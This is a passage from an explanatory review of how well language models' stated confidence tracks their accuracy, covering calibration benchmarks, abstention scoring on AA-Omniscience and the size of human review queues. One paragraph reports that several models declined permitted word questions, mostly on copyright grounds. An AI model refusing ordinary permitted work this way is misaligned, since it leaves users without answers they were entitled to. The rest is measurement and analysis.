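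Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best score, 0.103. An outside volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. A model that stated 50% for every answer would score 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so without correction, Flash-Lite's probabilities were less useful than a constant 50%. Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25% confidence or between 80% and 100%.

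Within each family and release, the larger model had the better score. Claude Opus beat Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Flash-Lite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that model scale and reasoning effort each predict better calibration. But the Brier score also improves when a model just gets more answers right, as it does for the always-90% model. The family comparisons therefore show that larger models give more accurate probabilities, but not how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge.

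Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation.

The paper also reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated. Gemini and Claude both had a Brier score of 0.103, so this ranking rests on a difference too small to appear in three decimal places. Comparing each model's score with a baseline supports the conclusion better. A model that always states its own overall accuracy $a$ has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.143 for Gemini. Gemini's actual score was 0.040 lower because it was more confident, on average, in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Claude got fewer questions right but reached the same score, so its confidence must have improved its score over its own baseline by more.

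The volunteer's confidence was more informative than Gemini's. At 70.5% accuracy, giving every answer the same 70.5% confidence would have scored 0.208. The volunteer scored 0.103 lower, which is half of the possible improvement, compared with 28% for Gemini. (The volunteer's accuracies by question type average 66%, but using that figure widens the gap.) Their Brier scores were nearly equal because Gemini was more accurate, while the volunteer knew better which answers to trust.

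Recognising the type of question cannot explain all of the volunteer's result. The volunteer got 88% of the calculations right, 92% of the spatial puzzles, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone who stated those percentages as their confidence for each type would have scored 0.157. The volunteer scored better, at 0.105, so the confidence values also separated right from wrong answers within the types. One person's results cannot represent people in general, and looking answers up may have made it easier to know when an answer was right.

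ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a random guesser who states 25% and scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. This baseline is stricter than it looks, because a guesser's failures are easy to predict. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says so would be perfectly calibrated, far more useful than the guesser, and would still score 0.24.

The treatment of refusals may also make some models look better than they are. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often declined the word questions, mostly on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which receives an average penalty of 0.1875, compared with 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence.

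Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first on Confidence Bench, but on HLE its accuracy and error add up to the highest total of all 53 models, and on Zhang and colleagues' chemistry questions it averaged 99.7% confidence at 72% accuracy. One possible explanation is that a question about a kiosk in Madrid is obviously unanswerable, whereas the wording of a hard chemistry question doesn't show whether the model's solution is right. The leading models were somewhat underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating 25% confidence but guessing correctly more often than that.

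### Confidence at equal accuracy

Differences in accuracy complicate all of these comparisons. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) largely removed them with a test called LifeEval. The model guesses a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age they have already reached, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

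Michael and colleagues then calculate the true probability from United States life tables. If a model guesses 84 with a margin of 5 years, they add up the chances of dying at each age from 79 to 89 for someone of that sex who has reached the given age. This probability is the model's score on the question. The best possible guesses average 56.8%, and nearly all the models came close to that, so their accuracy barely varied.

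They also measured how overconfidence changes with difficulty, defining a question's difficulty as one minus the highest score possible on it. The slope of overconfidence against difficulty would be about 1 for a model whose confidence never changed and 0 for a model whose confidence followed the true probability exactly.

| Model | Type | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope of overconfidence on difficulty |
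|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| OpenAI o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
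| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. The two groups' scores differed by less than 2 points, so the always-90% effect can't explain this gap. Claude Haiku 3 behaved almost exactly like a model that always states 80% confidence. The reasoning models' lower ECE agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that long, exploratory reasoning improves stated confidence, though most of the reasoning models also differed from the chat models in other ways.

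GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar ECEs, but their slopes show different kinds of miscalibration. Gemini's confidence followed difficulty closely but stayed about 10 points too high, so subtracting 10 points would correct most of its error. GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty only weakly. It was too confident on hard questions and less so, or not at all, on easy ones, so no single subtraction would correct most of its error.

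Size alone did not clearly improve the models' stated confidence. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model guessed more accurately than the 8-billion one, but it was overconfident by 18.5 points, compared with 11.5 for the smaller model. Neither model's confidence changed much with difficulty, though the larger model's changed slightly more.

Psychologists also find this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones in people, and call it the hard–easy effect. On the narrowest margin, the models' confidence averaged 34% when the true probability was under 10%. Michael and colleagues also gave the same models five existing tests. Averaged over the tests, confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on law-school logic problems, which they got right 59% of the time, and most were underconfident on school science and reading questions.

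The simplest explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. The always-90% effect works the same way, except that the test stays fixed while the models improve. The hard–easy effect would therefore lead us to expect calibration error to fall as a benchmark ages.

LifeEval gives a clean comparison but tests a narrow skill. Each question states the margin that determines its difficulty, and a reasoning model may be able to calculate the answer's probability from memorised life tables. Good results therefore show that a model can estimate a probability, which is different from detecting its own errors.

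### Confidence about questions or about the model

The difficulty of a LifeEval question is the same for every model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models' confidence reflects anything beyond this kind of shared difficulty. They gave 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, exam subjects, law, two levels of maths and scientific programming.

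Moran and Whiting asked each model whether it could answer each question, and the model replied yes or no. The general-knowledge questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The Wikipedia passages were removed, and the prompt asked whether the model could answer without them. In a second version, used on five of the benchmarks, a model that had succeeded with full information was asked whether it could have succeeded without that information. Moran and Whiting took one reply per question at temperature zero and measured separately whether the model got the question right.

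Moran and Whiting first asked how far the models agree about which questions are hard. Ordinary correlation underestimates this when some models answer yes more readily than others. Suppose model A answers yes to 700 of 1,000 questions and model B to 500, all of them among A's 700. They could have ranked the questions identically and used different cut-offs for yes, but the correlation between their answers is only 0.65. Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each answer depends on whether a normally distributed judgement falls above or below a cut-off, and which gives A and B a correlation of 1.

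A factor analysis of these correlations found one dominant shared scale on the general-knowledge questions. The scale was less complete on the exam and legal questions, where the analysis found three or four factors. On these benchmarks, models differed mainly in where they set their threshold on the scale. The maths and programming questions showed no clear shared scale, and the method's assumptions failed, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

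This shared scale predicted performance mostly on questions that every model got right or every model got wrong. On the remaining questions, where a confidence score would be most useful, confidence and performance were largely unrelated. How often a model said yes was also a poor predictor of how many questions it got right. Models that said yes more often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

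The next test uses the 200 questions in the example to which A says yes and B says no. If A's extra confidence reflects something about A, its advantage over B should be greater on those questions than on the rest. Moran and Whiting measured this as the rank correlation (Kendall's τ-b) across questions between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance. A value of zero means that relative confidence carries no information about relative performance.

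The values were barely above those from shuffled data, and the small remainder vanished after adjusting for overall differences in performance. That adjustment matters because a strong and a weak model can produce a positive correlation even if neither has any self-knowledge. Both succeed on easy questions and fail on very hard ones, so the strong model's advantage is on questions of medium difficulty. If both use the same difficulty scale but the strong model says yes up to a higher difficulty, its extra yeses also fall on those questions.

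The apparent exception on one of the maths benchmarks came entirely from pairs in which only one model reasons before replying. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it before answering. Moran and Whiting exclude this from self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. For a user, however, a model that checks by trying may be more helpful than one that judges its ability well without trying, provided that the extra computation is acceptable.

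The models' written reasoning about their confidence also contained information missing from their yes-or-no replies. A simple statistical model based on surface features of this text predicted success at least as well as the replies did on three of the six benchmarks.

### What follows if confidence describes the question

If a model reports low confidence on questions that most models fail, a developer can send those questions to a person or use more computation on them. But confidence that only reflects this shared difficulty is not enough for choosing between models. A system that gives each question to whichever model is more confident would do about as well by always choosing the model that is generally better at that kind of question.

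Likewise, a larger model's higher AUROC may partly come from predicting better which questions are hard for language models in general, as Kadavath and colleagues' swap test also suggested.

Shared difficulty may also become less useful as models improve. When a model fails most of the questions that look hard, a sense of difficulty catches most of its errors. Once it answers most of those questions correctly, a larger share of its remaining errors may be on questions that look easy, and general knowledge about difficulty would not flag those errors. This is an inference from Moran and Whiting's result, since they did not track errors across generations of models.

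Their design could also have missed self-knowledge that a finer measure would detect. A yes covers everything from 51% to 100%, so two models that are 95% and 60% sure give the same reply. The ranking model, which gives its right answers 100% confidence and its wrong ones 99%, would reply yes every time and appear to have no self-knowledge, despite its perfect AUROC. Few frontier models rank their answers that well, but many state most of their confidence levels near the top of the scale, where they would all become the same yes.

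Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no replies partly because models from different developers use percentage scales differently, and many developers do not release token probabilities. These are good reasons for comparing models with one another. But using one reply and one attempt per question adds noise to the measures of both confidence and ability. A model that solves a question 60% of the time is scored as either right or wrong on it, which weakens any correlation between relative confidence and relative ability. Repeated attempts would give a better estimate of each model's success rate.

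The main version also has the model state its confidence before it tries to answer. In HLE and Confidence Bench, the model gives its answer and probability together, so it can base its confidence on its working and on how well a particular answer fits. A model could have near-zero individual self-knowledge before an attempt and still be usefully able to detect errors after one.

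## Answering or abstaining on hard factual questions

A model that declines a question it would have got wrong shows some self-knowledge, even without stating a numerical confidence. Whether a model declines depends partly on discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. It also depends on how low that confidence must fall before the model abstains, which developers can change through training or a prompt. Benchmarks that count answers and abstentions measure the combined effect of both.

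### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. Models get no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

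Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly among all those it didn't answer correctly. It is easily misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

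The net score subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. The prompt doesn't include this rule. A model that answers only when it is at least 80% sure is following the instructions sensibly, but it forgoes expected points on every question where its confidence is between 50% and 80%.

The grading is lenient towards hedged guesses. In one of the examples given to the grader, the reply amounts to "I don't know who proposed this thought experiment, but it could have been either of these two philosophers," and one of the two is the right answer. This counts as not attempted, so it isn't penalized.

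A model that declined every question would have had a net score of zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but note that no model came close to declining everything, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version, which would lower the break-even confidence from 50% to 33%, though declining everything would still score zero.

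### Results on version 1

Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero at launch. The table below compares some launch results with later ones on the same version of the test. The share of wrong answers, the share of questions the model answered neither correctly nor incorrectly, and the last column, which leaves out partially correct answers, were calculated from the published figures.

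| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 | 71% |
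| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 | 77% |

The Gemini rows use accuracies and net scores from a March 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. The Fable rows come from a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra's accuracy (62.6%) and hallucination rate (51.3%) come from a secondary report. But they imply a net score of 43.4, which agrees with the 43 listed for one of Astra's reasoning settings in Artificial Analysis' September *AA-Omniscience* table.

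Comparisons across dates are only approximate. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the grading model, which generally raised scores slightly. Fable 5's net score was 40 when Artificial Analysis first tested it in June, and the September figures imply 43. The Fable scores also include answers from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes it some questions flagged by safety checks.

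The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but both models were right a little over 40% of the time when they answered. Haiku answered fewer questions correctly and declined to answer far more often.

Fable 5.1 and Astra have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 answered nearly 5 percentage points more questions correctly and nearly 5 points more incorrectly. It declined 6.6% of the questions, and the rest of its 9% in the "neither" column must be partially correct answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much a mistake matters. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, Astra scores 5 and Fable 5.1 scores −4.

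The step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is similar. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, as would happen if Fable 5.1 answered some questions that Fable 5 declined and got half of them right. Anthropic describes the same change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which abstains less on factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro provide better evidence of discrimination because their accuracy is almost the same. From the older model to the newer one, the share of wrong answers fell by 18 points, while the share of right answers fell by only 1. If 3.1 Pro had withheld the same number of Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random, the share of right answers would have fallen by about 11 points and the share of wrong ones by only 8. The newer model was therefore mostly declining questions it would have got wrong, unless new knowledge replaced many lost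 right answers. This doesn't show that 3.1 Pro had better self-knowledge, because Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly everything and may have had the same information about its likely errors without using it to abstain.

### How learning can raise the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate, the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than abstentions, can rise even when the model gives no more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then learns the answers to the 10 questions it used to decline, it gets 78 right and the same 22 wrong. Its rate rises to 100%, although the only change is 10 more correct answers.

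This matters for comparisons across generations because the questions a model declines are often ones it has partial knowledge of and could learn to answer with more training. The rate was 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 73% for Fable 5.1, although Fable gave fewer wrong answers. Fable could have reached its results without guessing on anything new, by learning the answers to some questions that Opus declined (24 percentage points) and some that Opus got wrong (7 points). The published totals can't show whether this happened.

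In OpenAI's models, by contrast, the hallucination rate fell from 81% to 51% between GPT-5 and Astra, as right answers rose by 24 points and wrong ones fell by 30. The hallucination rate can therefore rise or fall when accuracy improves.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the September table, 1%, which means that at most about 1% of its replies were wrong. A model that small is unlikely to know many specialist facts, so it almost certainly declined nearly every question.

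A low hallucination rate doesn't require any self-knowledge. Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right if it answered them all, but it declines nine out of ten at random. It then gets 6% of all questions right and 4% wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 4%. The answers it does give are still right only 60% of the time.

The hallucination rate also affects Artificial Analysis's widely quoted Intelligence Index, which now gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. A model that declines every question gets full marks on the second part. For a model with 68% right and 22% wrong, replacing one abstention with a right answer would barely change the combined score, because it would raise the hallucination rate as well as accuracy.

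### Version 1.1 and the Gemini 4 models

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that models had largely mastered. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon's is 11%. These figures are enough to recover some of the missing ones. With the net score $N$, accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$ all written as fractions,

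$$N=A-H(1-A),\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=\frac{N+H}{1+H}.$$

Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and it mostly declined the remaining 37%. Fable 5.1 answered about 22% wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%. Counting only right and wrong answers, Carbon was right 93% of the time and Fable 76%.

Carbon's 93% accuracy on the questions it answered is hard to explain by frequent abstention alone. If it had declined questions at random, it would have had to be able to answer 93% of all the questions correctly, and no model has scored above 68%. Carbon must have selectively declined many of the questions it would have got wrong, unless it declined a very large number that it would have got right.

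We can conclude much less from Argon's 4%. Argon is not among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score is at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 49%. A remarkably reliable model with 48% right and 2% wrong would fit these limits, but so would a model of little use with 5% right and 4% wrong. Knowing Argon's accuracy would mostly settle how useful it is.

### Separating caution from self-knowledge

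To separate the two, a tester needs to know how the model would have answered the questions it declined. The simplest way to find out is to run the test again without allowing abstention. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, get 10 wrong and decline 30, so they have the same accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. When forced to answer the questions they declined, model A gets 3 of the 30 right and model B gets 24.

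| Model | Right if it answers everything | Share of would-be wrong answers it declined | Share of would-be right answers it declined | AUROC of the decision to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 73% | 5% | 0.84 |
| B | 84 | 38% | 29% | 0.54 |

Model A declines most of the questions it would get wrong and almost none of those it would get right. Model B would answer more questions correctly if it tried them all, but it declines almost at random. The AUROC treats answering and declining as two levels of confidence, so it can be compared with the AUROC values for other signals.

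Forcing models to answer also has problems. One answer per question is a noisy measure of what a model knows, and some models might still refuse to answer.

Testers could instead state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and vary it. A model that discriminates well would drop wrong answers much faster than right ones as the penalty rose. If the model's answers didn't change with the penalty, the problem would be in how it acts on its confidence, and its discrimination could still be good. Artificial Analysis reports neither kind of result.

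Without such data, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Carbon has two plausible explanations. The first is that Fable may separate its right answers from its wrong ones as well as Carbon does, but answer at lower confidence. To match Carbon by declining more, Fable would have to withhold about 17 of its 22 points of wrong answers while giving up only about 9 of its 68 points of right ones. This would take an AUROC of roughly 0.83 among the questions it now answers, which is possible but demanding, since Yona and colleagues found a range of 0.70 to 0.85 in published work. The second is that Carbon separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than Fable does, at least on these questions.

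### Do larger models avoid fewer questions?

Before AA-Omniscience, the best-known evidence on abstention and scale was *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Zhou and colleagues tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams, and geography and science questions, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger and more heavily instructed models answered more questions correctly, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, which human checkers often overlooked. Despite the higher accuracy, there was still no range of easy questions on which users could safely trust the models.

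The fall in avoidance is weaker evidence of lost self-knowledge than it appears. Early models often gave off-topic replies because they didn't follow the question, and such replies count as avoidant even if the model didn't detect that it lacked the answer. Instruction tuning replaces many of these replies with answers, some right and some wrong, so errors can increase while the model's ability to recognise them stays the same. A test for lost self-knowledge would need to consider only explicit admissions of ignorance and check whether models made them on questions they couldn't answer correctly.

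The study also covers only models up to GPT-4 and often compares models that differ in both size and training. Scale seems to matter less in later data. Among open models on AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with size but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a hallucination rate of 51%, had a better net score than larger versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, did better than other models of its size and some larger ones. These models come from different developers and were trained differently, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, but they show that size alone is a poor guide to how often a model will guess.

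Newer commercial models follow the 2024 pattern only in part. Fable 5.1 attempts 93.4% of questions on version 1, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5, and declines less than Fable 5 did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro declined far more than Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra apparently declined more than GPT-5. Wrong answers on these questions also fell, from 49% for GPT-5 to 19% for Astra. The trend that Zhou and colleagues found therefore better describes the models and training methods of its time than a general effect of capability.

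### Questions that nobody can answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model should abstain only if it doesn't know the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that no model should answer outright. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises or outdated facts, and questions that depend on personal opinion. One example is a maths problem that leaves out a necessary quantity. The right response is to point out the issue or decline to give a definite answer.

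Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that increasing scale made little difference to how well they abstained. Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, and it did so even in maths and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most heavily. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the underlying problem.

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence, which seems to conflict with the result for reasoning. But they asked factual questions with known answers and required the models to state a confidence. A model can give a sensible probability when asked for one and still give a definite answer when it isn't. Training that rewards only correct answers may also encourage models to finish the problem, since nearly every training problem has a checkable answer and replying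 that the question is faulty would earn no reward.

Unanswerable questions also measure a narrower kind of self-knowledge. A model can notice that a maths problem lacks a quantity without knowing anything about its own abilities, and the correct response is the same for every model. Recognising gaps in its own knowledge is a separate ability, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Caution can distort these results too, because a model that declined every question would correctly decline all the unanswerable ones. A fair comparison therefore needs answerable questions of the same kind, to show how many the model declines by mistake.

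## How many errors a confidence threshold catches as accuracy rises

A developer who can't check every answer can have a person review only the least confident ones. How useful this review is depends on how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones (discrimination) and on how many errors there are.

### The review queue

Suppose a reviewer checks the least confident 10% of a model's answers and spots every error among them. Assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the mean for wrong answers is $d$ standard deviations lower. The scale of the scores doesn't matter, because only their order determines which answers are checked. AUROC then equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to $d=1.19$,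 and 0.65 to $d=0.54$.

Put the centre of the wrong answers at zero and let accuracy be $a$. The cut-off $t$ that sends 10% of all answers to the reviewer solves

$$a\,\Phi(t-d)+(1-a)\,\Phi(t)=0.10.$$

The reviewer catches a share $\Phi(t)$ of the errors, and missed errors make up $(1-a)(1-\Phi(t))$ of all answers.

| Accuracy | AUROC | Share of errors caught | Missed errors per 100 answers | Errors among the 10 reviewed |
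|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.80 | 26% | 22.3 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 42% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0.65 | 22% | 3.9 | 1.1 |

At 70% accuracy, 100 answers contain 30 errors but the queue has only ten places, so even a perfect ranking would catch only a third of the errors. At 95% accuracy, all five errors would fit, so the share caught rises to 42% even though AUROC hasn't changed.

If AUROC drops to 0.65 as accuracy rises, the reviewer catches 22% of errors, down from 26% at 70% accuracy. Users are still much better off, because missed errors fall from 22.3 to 3.9 per 100 answers. In this example, the share caught falls below 26% only if AUROC drops below about 0.68. To bring the share back to 42% at an AUROC of 0.65, the developer would have to expand the review queue from 10% of answers to 24%.

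The share of reviewed answers that are wrong falls from about three quarters at 70% accuracy to just over one in ten in the last row. A reviewer who keeps finding correct answers may stop checking carefully, which would make the real catch rate lower than the calculated one.

AUROC alone does not determine these numbers. Suppose that 60% of a model's errors have lower confidence than every right answer, and the other 40% are indistinguishable from right answers, as self-consistent errors are when confidence is measured by sample agreement. AUROC is again 0.80, but at 95% accuracy the least confident tenth of answers contains 63% of the errors, compared with 42% under the normal curves. The developer cannot catch most of the remaining errors without reviewing nearly every answer.

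A developer might also keep the cut-off fixed instead of the queue. If accuracy rises from 70% to 95% and the two curves stay where they are, the old cut-off still catches 26% of errors, but the queue shrinks to 4.4% of answers. If the newer model is also more confident in its mistakes, some errors that used to fall below the cut-off will now score above it.

### Measured queues

In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) measured this for models that classify a news article's attitude towards a named person or organisation as negative, neutral or positive. Their main classifiers were encoders, language models that label text instead of writing it. For the confidence score, they averaged the probabilities from 30 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off.

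| Test set | Error rate overall | Error rate in the least confident 10% | Share of all errors in that tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AspectBench, Slovenian | 7.6% | 33.6% | 44% |
| AspectBench, Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 13.2% | 42.2% | 32% |
| NewsMTSC, English | 16.5% | 45.2% | 27% |
| SentiCoref, Slovenian | 20.1% | 41.7% | 21% |

The share of errors in the queue is highest where errors are rarest, as the calculation predicts. The normal curves produce these shares at AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.82, and Chatterjee and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.82 with their three best confidence signals, so the curves are a reasonable approximation here. But the shares come from four different datasets, not from one task on which a model improved.

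In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three instruction-tuned generative models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 questions that require calculations from company reports. The models' accuracy was between 60% and 70%. Reviewing the 10% of answers with the lowest P(True) caught 18% to 22% of errors, and reviewing the lowest 20% caught 32% to 37%. With a probe on the models' internal states, these figures were higher, at 22% to 27% and 38% to 45%.

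The totals don't show how poorly a threshold can do on errors that a model repeated in all eight of its samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, reviewing the 20% of answers selected by P(True) caught 36% of all errors but only 7% of the repeated ones, whereas random selection would have caught 20% of the repeated ones. Answers on which the model showed uncertainty had taken up the review queue. The probe caught 26% of Llama's repeated errors and 33% to 40% of those from the other two models. It has to be retrained for each task, since moving it to a second set of financial questions lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

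Repeated errors were also most common in the most accurate of the three models. They made up about 62% of errors for Qwen3-8B, which was right 70% of the time, and 13% for Llama, which was right 60% of the time. The models come from different developers, so accuracy may not be the cause. Still, two models with fairly similar error counts can need quite different kinds of checking.

A team can use a model's confidence to rank answers for review, but the confidence must be well calibrated to show when reviewing can stop. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a model to sort patients' treatments into successive lines of therapy, and estimated from its stated confidence how many errors remained in the unreviewed cases. The estimated error rate didn't fall below 5% until reviewers had checked 84% of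 patients. The true error rate fell below 5% after they had checked about 63%, so a team relying on the model's confidence would have reviewed another 21% of patients, whose cases mostly needed no correction.

### Decision models

A decision model chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text. The company TypeSafe introduced this type of model with Jev, which it says it trained to give calibrated probabilities, and several other developers followed in 2026. Decision models are cheap and answer in well under a second, so developers can use them to make or check large numbers of small decisions. The probabilities that come with every answer also make it convenient to set a review threshold.

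The threshold needs some care, because Jev returns a "confidence" as well as the probabilities. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula for $K$ options as

$$c=\frac{p_{\max}-1/K}{1-1/K},$$

which is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A confidence of 0.90 therefore means a probability of 0.925 with four options and 0.95 with two. The medical and hallucination results below use the probabilities themselves.

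Special training may not be necessary for good calibration. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found an average ECE of 0.074 for Jev over 33 datasets and 0.075 for an open-weight Qwen model. A Gemma model did much worse, at 0.184.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest medical test, of 13 decision models on 1,273 four-option exam questions. The table shows what would happen if a reviewer checked every answer with a probability below 0.90.

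| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors | Answers to review | Share of errors caught | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | 89.1% | 0.895 | 137 | 23% | 81% | 26 |
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 88.3% | 0.901 | 149 | 31% | 90% | 15 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 84.8% | 0.865 | 194 | 35% | 86% | 28 |
| Clef Flash | 73.7% | 0.766 | 335 | 62% | 86% | 47 |
| Solar Decide (Upstage) | 82.6% | 0.811 | 221 | 20% | 50% | 110 |
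| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 345 | 41% | 72% | 96 |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 411 | 84% | 99% | 6 |

Kev 4B, the least accurate of the 13 models, has the fewest missed errors, but only because it rarely gives a probability of 0.90 or above, so 84% of its answers go to the reviewer. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave 979 answers at 0.90 or above, and 26 of them were wrong. That error rate of 2.7% is low, but those 26 answers make up 19% of the model's errors.

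The two Solar models show that a fixed threshold may not miss fewer errors as accuracy rises. The main model made 124 fewer errors than the Flash version, and half as many of its answers needed review, but it left 110 errors above the threshold, compared with 96 for Flash. That increase could be chance, but missed errors clearly did not fall in proportion to total errors. AUROC was about the same for both, so the main model had mostly become more confident in both its right answers and its mistakes. Between the two Clef models, AUROC rose along with accuracy, missed errors fell from 47 to 28, and the share of answers needing review fell from 62% to 35%. A developer who changes models should therefore reset the threshold using answers already marked right or wrong.

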